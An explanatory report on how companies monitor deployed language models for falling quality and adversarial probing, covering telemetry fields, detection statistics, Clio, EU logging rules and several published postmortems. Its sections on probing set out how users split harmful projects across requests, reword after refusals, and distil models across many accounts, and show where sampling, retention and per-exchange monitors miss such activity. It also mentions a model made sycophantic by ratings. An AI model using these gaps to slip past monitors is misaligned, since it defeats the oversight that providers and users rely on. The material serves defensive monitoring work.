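# Monitoring deployed language models for falling output quality and adversarial probing

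## What is monitored, by whom and for what

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chat assistants and coding tools, and to other businesses through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers test a model before release, but only on a limited set of tasks under controlled conditions. After release, users make requests that no tester thought of, and the company keeps changing the system that answers them. The company therefore continues to monitor the system, and two of its main concerns are that the answers are getting worse and that some requests are attempts to get past the model's safeguards or copy its capabilities. Work on both starts with telemetry, the records a running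 system keeps of requests, responses, accounts and its own operation.

### The layers behind a model's name

The model a user picks by name is a system with several layers. The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers (usually billions) that training produced and that hold whatever the model has learned. Inference software runs the weights on computer chips. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then draws one of the likelier tokens. Because the draw is partly random, the same request can get two different answers even when nothing in the system has changed. Routing determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request. The outer layer, the harness, consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that users do not normally see), the tools the model can call, its memory of earlier conversations, and default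 settings such as how long it reasons before it answers.

Any of these layers can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a model called chat-latest, a label that points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved the label to a new version in August 2026 and again in October, and it advises businesses to build their products on other models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the bugs it describes to routing and inference software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes later problems to the harness, and customers who called the API directly noticed nothing. Improvements can also occur without a change of name. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in two of its GPT-6 models and told customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, since the old results no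 longer applied.

### Quality decay and probing

Quality decay is a fall in how well a deployed system does its users' tasks, whatever the cause. Drift is the wider term and covers any change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour, for better or worse. If the average answer becomes a third shorter, that is drift, but it is decay only if users are now missing something they needed. They may well prefer the shorter answers. Inputs drift too. When the school year starts and requests for homework help surge, a model's measured success rate can move even though nobody has changed the model. Most of what a monitor can easily measure is drift, and deciding whether it is also decay takes further judgement.

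Probing means sending requests to find a way past a model's safeguards, or to extract its abilities, rather than to use the service. In the simplest case, someone keeps asking for something the model refuses to give, and a monitor can count the refusals and near-identical requests in that account. Someone can also spread a harmful project over several requests that each look innocent, so that the harm becomes visible only when the requests are read together. A company that wants to train its own model on the outputs of a rival's, a practice called distillation, needs a great many answers, but the individual questions may be ordinary schoolwork or programming. If a monitor can detect distillation at all, it is from the volume of requests and the pattern across accounts.

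A monitor's effectiveness therefore depends a good deal on the unit it examines. The smallest unit is the exchange, which is one request and the model's response. A monitor that judges each exchange alone has a fair chance of detecting someone who keeps asking for the same forbidden thing, a poor chance of detecting someone who splits a project across several requests, and almost no chance of detecting someone who is copying the model. Judging each request in light of earlier ones, which researchers call stateful detection, helps in all three cases but requires the company to store earlier requests.

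### The monitoring loop

Monitoring for quality and monitoring for probing follow the same loop. The system records something, a program or a person scores it, the monitor compares the score with a threshold, someone reviews what crosses the threshold, and the company responds.

Suppose a company gives its coding assistant the same 500 programming tasks every night. It records the answers, runs the code to score each one, and compares the pass rate with its usual level. If the pass rate drops below a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which is a signal that a measured series has changed. An engineer then looks for the cause and, if there is a real fault, undoes the change that caused it.

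Monitoring for adversarial probing produces flags, which mark a single exchange or account as suspicious. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning by email, and if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. Individual users face milder measures at first. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and it blocks a user outright only when it is highly confident of a violation. For OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking abilities, *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access during a review, with a way to appeal, and acknowledges that the monitors will occasionally flag legitimate security research.

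Companies differ most over human review. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets authorised employees read flagged material with a manager's approval, but skips this review for customers approved for modified monitoring. In April 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described abuse detection on Bedrock, its service for running many companies' models, as fully automated, with no human reading anything. By July, AWS's *Data retention* mentioned models whose makers require human review by Amazon as a condition of access. Without human review, the classifier's errors directly affect how the company responds to flagged cases.

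The two jobs share a loop, but a person who is probing, unlike a software fault, can notice a refusal and change course, so a threshold that worked last month may work less well now. The two jobs can also interfere with each other. A company can answer a flagged request with a weaker or more restricted model, known as a fallback, and a user who does not know about the switch just sees a worse answer. OpenAI shows some users a notice that their request needs extra safety checks and that they can retry with a faster model, which may handle complex requests less well. A quality monitor that included such answers without recording the switch would register a decline caused by the company's own defence against probing.

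### Who can watch what

The provider has the widest view. It receives the traffic of every customer on its own service, so it can compare accounts, and it knows or can find out when it changed a layer. But it seldom learns whether an answer was good enough in use, such as whether the code worked once a customer installed it or whether a legal summary left out an important clause. Its privacy promises also limit what it can monitor. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their exchanges. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks on each request as it arrives.

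The company that makes a model does not always run it. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the maker's software into accounts the maker cannot access, so the maker cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' requests and answers. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic for certain models for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection and does not share that traffic with the maker. AWS has reserved the right to share summary figures from its classifiers. A maker in this position depends on its distributor to notice probing of its model.

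A business that builds on someone else's model sees only its own traffic, but it knows far more about that traffic than the provider does. It has whole sessions, knows who its users are, and can often tell whether the task succeeded. Providers have begun to give such businesses tools for monitoring their users. In June 2026 OpenAI added scores that rate both a request and its answer for harmful content, and a dashboard of blocked requests broken down by end user. Microsoft offers counts and lists of potentially abusive users. Businesses can also help providers monitor use by attaching a safety identifier to each request. This is a code, containing no personal details, that lets the provider tell one end user from another. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the providers that accept such codes. If a business does not send them, OpenAI may suspend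 the whole organisation over suspicious activity by one of its users.

An outside customer sees only its own requests and the replies. It can send a fixed set of questions every week and compare the answers. Some APIs also return a code that identifies the current server configuration, which Microsoft tells customers to check for backend changes. These methods may be enough to detect that a model has changed, but they can't detect probing, which takes place in other people's traffic.

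### How often a monitor is wrong

Four numbers measure how well a monitor distinguishes harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 exchanges, 20 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

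People easily confuse the last two. Three in four of this monitor's flags fall on harmless exchanges, not one in twenty as its 5% false-positive rate might suggest, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. The share of wrong flags rises as harm becomes rarer, and real attacks can be much rarer than 2%. Overall accuracy is not a useful summary either. This monitor classifies 947 exchanges in 1,000 correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly.

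Filling in the table also requires knowing whether each of the 1,000 exchanges was harmful. On a live service, reviewers mostly read what the monitor has flagged, so they can estimate precision, but the four harmful exchanges it missed are among 935 that nobody has read. A reviewer who read 100 of those at random would find fewer than one on average. Recall is therefore much harder to measure than precision, and a company that quotes a figure for it must have obtained missed cases by planting test attacks or by reading a lot of harmless traffic.

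### What practitioners told NIST

The problem of unknown truth comes up again in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a survey by the US standards agency, NIST, of what people who do this work find hard. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts, and a larger one for members of its AI consortium. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Staff also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87, with a cutoff of June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and staff sorted excerpts from the papers under the same themes.

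This is testimony, taken down in notes rather than recorded, and it shows which problems practitioners complain of but not how common or damaging those problems are. The review's cutoff also predates both of Anthropic's published accounts of falling quality.

The report sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including the system's transparency and the quality of its output. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring for breaches of laws and rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring for broad effects on human flourishing. Falling output quality belongs mostly under functionality, but it can have causes in other categories,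 such as a routing fault, which is an operational problem. Adversarial probing falls under security, where the report says little about it. The only barrier listed for security alone is deceptive behaviour by AI systems, not by their users. Under compliance, the report does list poor tracking of terms-of-service violations as a gap.

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, areas that have had too little attention, from barriers, known obstacles to doing the work well. Four of their barriers apply directly to the monitoring loop.

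- **Drift.** Participants asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and what happens to the measurement of drift when a company acts quickly on what its monitors find, since each repair changes the thing under measurement. They also wanted agreed baselines and agreed limits on deviation from them, and the report counts the lack of these as a gap.
- **Ground truth.** To score an answer one needs a correct answer to hold it against. For live traffic, as the report notes from the literature, correct labels often come late, cost a lot or do not exist.
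- **Fragmented logs.** One request may pass through many machines and several programs, each with its own records, and someone has to join these up before anyone can say what happened. With several AI agents at work at once, delays in communication make it impossible to capture the state of all of them at a single moment.
- **Privacy.** Participants asked whether they could check a system's reliability from its logs without intruding on its users. Removing names is not always enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can be enough to identify them, and the more a company blurs its records the less it can learn from them.

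The report adds that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring, and it leaves open who should do the monitoring. Anthropic encountered the privacy barrier when users complained about Claude in August 2025. It found that its own controls kept engineers from examining many of the faulty exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

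## What the logs record and what each signal can show

Most telemetry starts as a log record, a set of fields that the system writes for each exchange. The record below is fictional and much shorter than a real one. In it, a programmer has asked a company's coding assistant to repair a database script.

```
Time                       6 October 2026, 14:02:11
Server group, software     C, build 412
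Harness                    system prompt 31, tools 9
Input tokens               18,400 (0 from cache)
Output tokens              212
Time to first token        4.8 seconds
Error code                 none
Refusal                    no
Language                   English in, English out
Code parses                no
Tool calls                 2, of which 1 failed
Mean log-probability       -0.61
User's next action         tried again after 20 seconds
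Topic                      database script repair
Most similar request       0.97, same account, 3 minutes earlier
Requests in past hour      46
Account age                9 days
Payment card               on 4 accounts
Network address            210 accounts this week
Activation probe           0.04
```

Some of these fields come directly from a clock or a counter. Others, such as topic and refusal, come from a classifier and may be wrong.

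### Operation and output

Latency is the time a user waits, usually measured for a language model as the time to the first token. Engineers track the median and the 95th percentile, the wait that only one request in twenty exceeds, because an average can hide a small share of slow requests. A 4.8-second wait on an input of 18,400 tokens, roughly 14,000 words, might point to an overloaded server, but long inputs also take longer to process. The error rate, failed requests divided by all requests, can stay at zero while quality falls, because a server that delivers a bad answer on time returns no error code.

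The zero beside the input tokens, which marks a cache miss, is odder. A provider can save its calculations for the start of a request, typically the system prompt and the earlier conversation, and reuse them when another request starts the same way. A miss means there was nothing to reuse. Misses are normal at the start of a conversation or after a pause long enough for the saved work to expire, but this programmer had sent nearly the same request three minutes earlier. Perhaps routing sent the new request to a different server, or perhaps something in the harness changed its opening lines.

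The answer itself is short for a repair to a long script, although the right repair may be a single line. It also fails a parser, a program that checks code for syntax errors without running it. Simple checks like these can catch serious faults. One of the bugs that Anthropic traced in 2025 put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors into code. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A monitor that runs the same test on live traffic has to allow for users who want a translation.

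Refusal counts can help detect both falling quality and adversarial probing. If refusals rise across all accounts just after an update, the new version may be too cautious. If they rise in only one account, its user may be testing the safeguards.

The inference software can log the probability of each token it draws. The field in the record is the average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, here −0.61. Since e^0.61 is about 1.84, the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.84 equally likely tokens. If this company's coding answers normally average −0.25, equivalent to 1.28 tokens, this answer was unusually uncertain. A fault in the system could explain that, but so could a script in a rare programming language. The measure also misses errors that the model makes with confidence.

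### Users, requests and accounts

Ratings come directly from users, but many people never leave one, and those who do may not be typical. People also tend to rate flattery highly, as OpenAI found in 2025 when training on thumbs-up ratings helped make a model sycophantic. Complaints contain more detail, but their number varies even when output quality is steady, and Anthropic found the first reports of its 2025 bugs hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

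What users do next is often easier to collect. A monitor can measure edits by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the version the user kept, then dividing by the length of the text. A retry, like the one in the record, often means the answer failed. It may also mean the user is rewording a request to get past a refusal, or wants a second version to compare.

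To measure how similar two requests are, the monitor uses an embedding model to turn each one into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. The maximum is 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower.

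Timing can show whether a person or a program is sending the requests. A monitor divides the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by the average gap. The result is near 0 for a program that sends one request every ten seconds and about 1 for requests that arrive at random. This ratio doesn't separate harmful programs from harmless ones, since many paying customers automate their requests.

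Account fields matter most when a monitor compares many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the signs that linked accounts it attributes to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Anthropic also relied on network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, for its attributions. In one of its examples, a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst is harmless alone but became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. This evidence comes from one company describing its rivals, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often ordinary customers produce the same signs.

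### Activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally when answering a request. They can contain information that is missing from the answer, but they take up far too much space to keep. A hypothetical model with 80 layers might compute 8,192 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, the 18,612 tokens in this exchange would produce about 24 gigabytes of activations, compared with less than a tenth of a megabyte of text. A company can instead run a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, while the model is working, and log only the probe's score. Outside customers cannot do this, nor can the maker of a model that runs on somebody else's servers. The company has to recheck the probe after the model's weights change, because the same numbers may no longer mean the same thing.

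### Reading the fields together

The record more likely comes from a programmer on a small team in a shared office who can't get a script fixed than from someone probing the model. The assistant refused nothing, the topic is ordinary, the probe score is low, and the code is broken. The account fields alone would look suspicious, because the account is nine days old, it repeats nearly identical requests, its card pays for three other accounts, and it shares a network address with hundreds more.

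To find out why, an engineer would group similar exchanges by server and build. If code from group C fails to parse more often than code from the other groups, the fault is probably in that group. If every group has got worse since system prompt 31 went live, the harness is more likely to be at fault. If the other exchanges haven't changed, this may just be one bad answer. The server group and build number don't measure quality, but the engineer needs them to locate a fault.

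The table lists the signals side by side. Not all companies compute them the same way. A participant in the NIST workshops complained to Rao and colleagues that inconsistent metrics across uses made it hard to build shared monitoring tools.

| Signal | How a monitor computes it | Mainly serves | Innocent cause of a worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operation** | | | |
| Latency | Median and 95th percentile of time to first token | Quality | More users upload long documents |
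| Errors | Failed requests ÷ all requests | Quality | One customer's program sends malformed requests |
| Token counts | Tokens in and out, per request and account | Both | A customer starts a large translation job |
| Cache misses | Share of input tokens with no saved work to reuse | Quality | Many new conversations |
| **Output** | | | |
| Length | Output tokens against the usual figure for the topic | Quality | Users ask for brief answers |
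| Refusals | Share of answers that a classifier marks as refusals | Both | A news event prompts sensitive questions |
| Unexpected language | Language detector on request and answer | Quality | Language lessons |
| Malformed code | Share of code answers that fail a parser | Quality | Fragments meant for a larger file |
| Failed tool calls | Failed calls ÷ all calls | Quality | An outside website is down |
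| Token probabilities | Average log-probability of the tokens drawn | Quality | More poetry, less routine code |
| **Users** | | | |
| Ratings | Positive ratings ÷ all ratings | Quality | New users have different tastes |
| Retries | Share of answers followed by a near-identical request | Both | Users want alternatives |
| Edits | Changes to the text ÷ its length | Quality | Users insert their own names and formatting |
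| Complaints | Reports per 1,000 users, by theme | Quality | A popular post encourages people to report |
| **Requests** | | | |
| Topic | Classifier label or cluster | Both | Exam season |
| Similarity | Closeness of two embeddings | Probing | A business fills in the same template all day |
| Volume | Requests per account per hour | Probing | A coding agent makes dozens of requests for one task |
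| Timing | Variation in the gaps between requests | Probing | A scheduled nightly job |
| **Accounts** | | | |
| Payment | Accounts per card | Probing | An employer pays for its staff |
| Network address | Accounts per address | Probing | A university shares one address |
| Creation pattern | New accounts per hour with matching details | Probing | A class signs up together |
| **Model internals** | | | |
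| Activations | Score from a probe | Probing | A historian asks about chemical weapons |

### Sampling, aggregation and retention

Storing and scoring every exchange in full is expensive and intrusive, so a company may keep only a sample. Suppose it handles ten million exchanges a day and keeps a random 1%. A fault that affects one exchange in a thousand will appear in the sample about 100 times a day. But if an account sends 40 requests, there is a 67% chance (0.99 to the power of 40) that the sample contains none of them. If someone splits a harmful project across two requests, the chance that the sample contains both is 1 in 10,000.

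Monitoring for probing therefore works better if the company samples whole accounts, or runs a check that takes little compute on every request and keeps more detail about the ones it flags. Keeping every flagged exchange makes the stored records unrepresentative, so analysts have to correct for this before calculating an average. They count an exchange that had a 1% chance of selection as 100 exchanges, and one that was certain to be kept as one.

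Aggregation means replacing individual records with totals and averages, which cost less to store and reveal less about users. The information lost depends on how the records are grouped. If server group C handles 5% of traffic and its rate of broken code rises from 2% to 6%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%. A company that stored only the overall rate could easily miss the fault and could not later break the rate down by group to find it. The company also needs to store the number of exchanges behind each average so that it can later estimate how much of a change is noise. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that measuring and recording uncertainty in monitoring is "extremely important and underappreciated".

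Retention is how long the company keeps records. A team that writes a better test for broken code can run it only on answers the company still has. Monitoring for probing depends even more on old records. Under the 30-day limit that AWS applies to certain models on Bedrock, a monitor can't compare today's request with the text of one from two months ago. One compromise is to delete the text early and keep the numerical fields longer, though those fields can still identify people.

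### Summaries of conversations

Companies can also have a model summarise conversations, so that staff can see patterns without reading the originals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. An embedding model turns the answers into lists of numbers, and k-means groups similar lists into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, and the system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

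Besides telling a model to omit private details, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations and uses another model to remove cluster summaries that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues also treat information about small groups, such as a business with 15 employees, as private. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because the usual ones are hard to apply to free text, but an audit using 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters. To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio recovered the broad categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort because they often change subject.

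Anthropic removes much of this protection when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see the results. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were acting together and removed them. Clio can also reveal mistakes in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score conversations for concern and compared its scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across clusters, the scores and flags had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit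 text. The comparison treats the Claude model's scores as correct, so it would not reveal harm that both systems missed.

The method detects patterns, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. An empty result also does not prove that a harmful pattern is absent. A cluster may include innocent users, and Anthropic says it does not automatically act against accounts based on clusters alone.

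Other companies and researchers have since taken up the problem. Rao and colleagues cite Clio and work by Chatterji and colleagues as attempts to publish general findings about use without exposing individuals, while other monitoring tools keep everything inside the company and rely on separate safeguards. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries. Clio's privacy claims are open to this challenge because they rest on tests, which cover only the leaks their designers thought to look for.

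### What zero data retention hides

Even these summaries require stored conversations, and under zero data retention the provider has none. If the programmer's employer had signed such an agreement, the provider could still have logged the time, server, token counts and latency. It might also have kept the parser's result, depending on the contract. But an engineer could not have reread the broken answer, and a monitor could not have compared the wording of the request with earlier ones. The provider also could not have tried a new classifier on the old traffic.

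Anthropic excludes these customers from Clio's studies of general use. It runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues list "trusted organizations with Zero Retention agreements" among the exceptions. With these customers, the provider relies more on vetting them beforehand and on what they report.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will soon set a legal minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, and Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A recruitment tool is usually high-risk, but a general chat assistant built on the same model is not high-risk just because the model is powerful.

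Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially in a way that its original assessment did not foresee. They must also support monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market, and by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, has to work out which events matter. Recording build and harness versions would be sensible, since they show when the system changed. The article does not expressly require the full text of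 every exchange.

The EU AI Act requires providers (*Article 19*) and deployers (*Article 26*) to keep these logs if the logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left their wording unchanged but set new dates. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission has until 2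 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plans providers must write to monitor their systems after sale.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order developers of the systems it supervises to retain any data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. This could affect ordinary chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, whether or not they count as high-risk.

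## How the quality of a deployed system falls

A model's weights do not degrade with use, so if its answers get worse, probably either someone has changed a layer of the system or users have started giving it harder tasks. Outsiders can seldom tell which, and companies seldom publish the details. The fullest accounts come from two postmortems (engineering reports on a fault after its repair) by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. Together they describe seven faults, with at least one originating in each layer from the weights to the harness.

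### Routing and inference software: Anthropic, August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began routing some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured these servers for an upcoming version of the service that could take in a million tokens at once, and the servers gave worse answers to shorter requests. Anthropic says the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The error was much rarer on other companies' platforms, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the correction reached the last platform on 18 September.

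A fault of this size hardly changes the average. Suppose the success rate on some set of tasks is normally 80% but drops to 60% for requests sent to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall rate would fall only to 79.84%. Even in the worst hour, it would be 76.8%.

Individual users could be affected much more severely, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky": once a server has handled a request, the follow-ups usually go to the same server. For example, 100 users might send 50 requests each, and 40 of those 5,000 requests (0.8%) might get bad answers. If the bad answers fell at random, about a third of the users would see one or two and probably think nothing of it. With sticky routing, one user could get all 40. That user would report that Claude had become useless, while the other 99 would truthfully report that it was fine. The real distribution was less extreme.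 About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during this period.

Meanwhile Anthropic had introduced two more bugs, both in the software that picks tokens. On 25 August, a misconfiguration on its servers with TPUs (Google's AI chips) began to give high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit the context, which produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

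The other bug resulted from a repair. The software draws each token from a shortlist of the most probable candidates, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the model was set to always choose it, and engineers added a workaround. Two steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025, engineers fixed this mismatch and, believing they had dealt with the underlying cause, removed the workaround.

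The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Suppose a line of code needs a closing bracket, and the model gives the bracket a probability of 90% and two wrong tokens 6% and 4%. If the shortcut omits the bracket, the software chooses one of the wrong tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

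The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and then fail. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back there on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 led to another rollback on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too. They then replaced the shortcut with the exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

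Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks by engineers, and an initial release to a small group, but it gives several reasons why this wasn't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that checks only the finished work. The evaluations were also noisy and did not run continuously on production systems, and a test that bypasses the live routing cannot find a routing fault. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on production systems and to use more sensitive tests to distinguish working from broken software.

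Users began complaining to the company in early August, and by the end of the month the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for it to open an investigation. But the three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like standard maintenance.

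### The harness: Anthropic, March and April 2026

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published a postmortem of another three faults. All three were in the harness, mainly that of Claude Code.

The earliest was a deliberate change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much Claude reasons before it answers. Some users had found that Opus 4.6 on high effort took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company changed it back to high.

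Fortune (2026) wrote in mid-April that developers' complaints appeared to be connected to changes Anthropic had made "quietly", but it also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the changelog had listed the new default. Both descriptions are fair, since a change can be public and still go unnoticed by most of the people it affects. Anthropic's claim that it never intentionally degrades its models is harder to accept as stated, because it knowingly gave up a little quality for speed, a trade-off it now calls wrong.

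The next fault was an ordinary bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see at each later step why it made its earlier edits. After a session has been idle for an hour, the provider's saved calculations have expired, and resuming means processing the whole conversation again. On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this processing by dropping the old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Instead, Claude Code dropped it again at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

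The bug also showed up in the telemetry. Because the deletions kept changing the conversation, the affected requests caused cache misses, which use up a customer's allowance faster. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out early. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions would probably have shown a jump on 26 March, long before anyone could have measured forgetfulness. Anthropic does not say whether anyone was monitoring such a chart.

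Human reviewers, automated reviewers, several kinds of software test and the company's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later tested its automated review tool on the faulty code. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

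The last fault was an instruction added to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, a difference too small to detect without a large number of tasks. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

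InfoQ (2026) concludes from the case that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from its customers and that the company's tests were too narrow. Anthropic now wants more staff to use the exact public version, and it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model. After a waiting period, it will gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence.

### What one team's logs could prove

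While Anthropic was still investigating, some users began to measure the decline themselves. Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, opened issue 42796 on Claude Code's public GitHub page. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) dates the issue to 2 April. She wrote that her team had noticed Claude Code getting worse at complex engineering work since February and had analysed months of logs to find out why, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

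The analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April 2026. An analysis with the same figures also appears under the name of a GitHub user, benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, who explains that Claude wrote it from "my extensive data". The sessions therefore seem to be largely one engineer's work, on four related projects. These are some of the main measurements:

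| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

This is good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently in these sessions. The changes are large and in the same direction, and the first two columns come from records of what the tool did rather than opinions of it. A coding assistant, like a programmer, is likely to break something if it edits a file without reading it.

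The analysis is much weaker on the cause. It attributes the decline to a change in early March that hid Claude's reasoning from users, and describes the timing as matching "precisely". bcherny, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that this change affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. But benvanik had also estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block, whose length had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the visible reasoning. By this estimate, the median length had already fallen by 67% in late February, before Anthropic hid any reasoning. bcherny did not dispute that fall and named two changes that could have contributed. Opus 4.6 had begun setting its own reasoning length on 9 February, and medium effort had become the default in early March.

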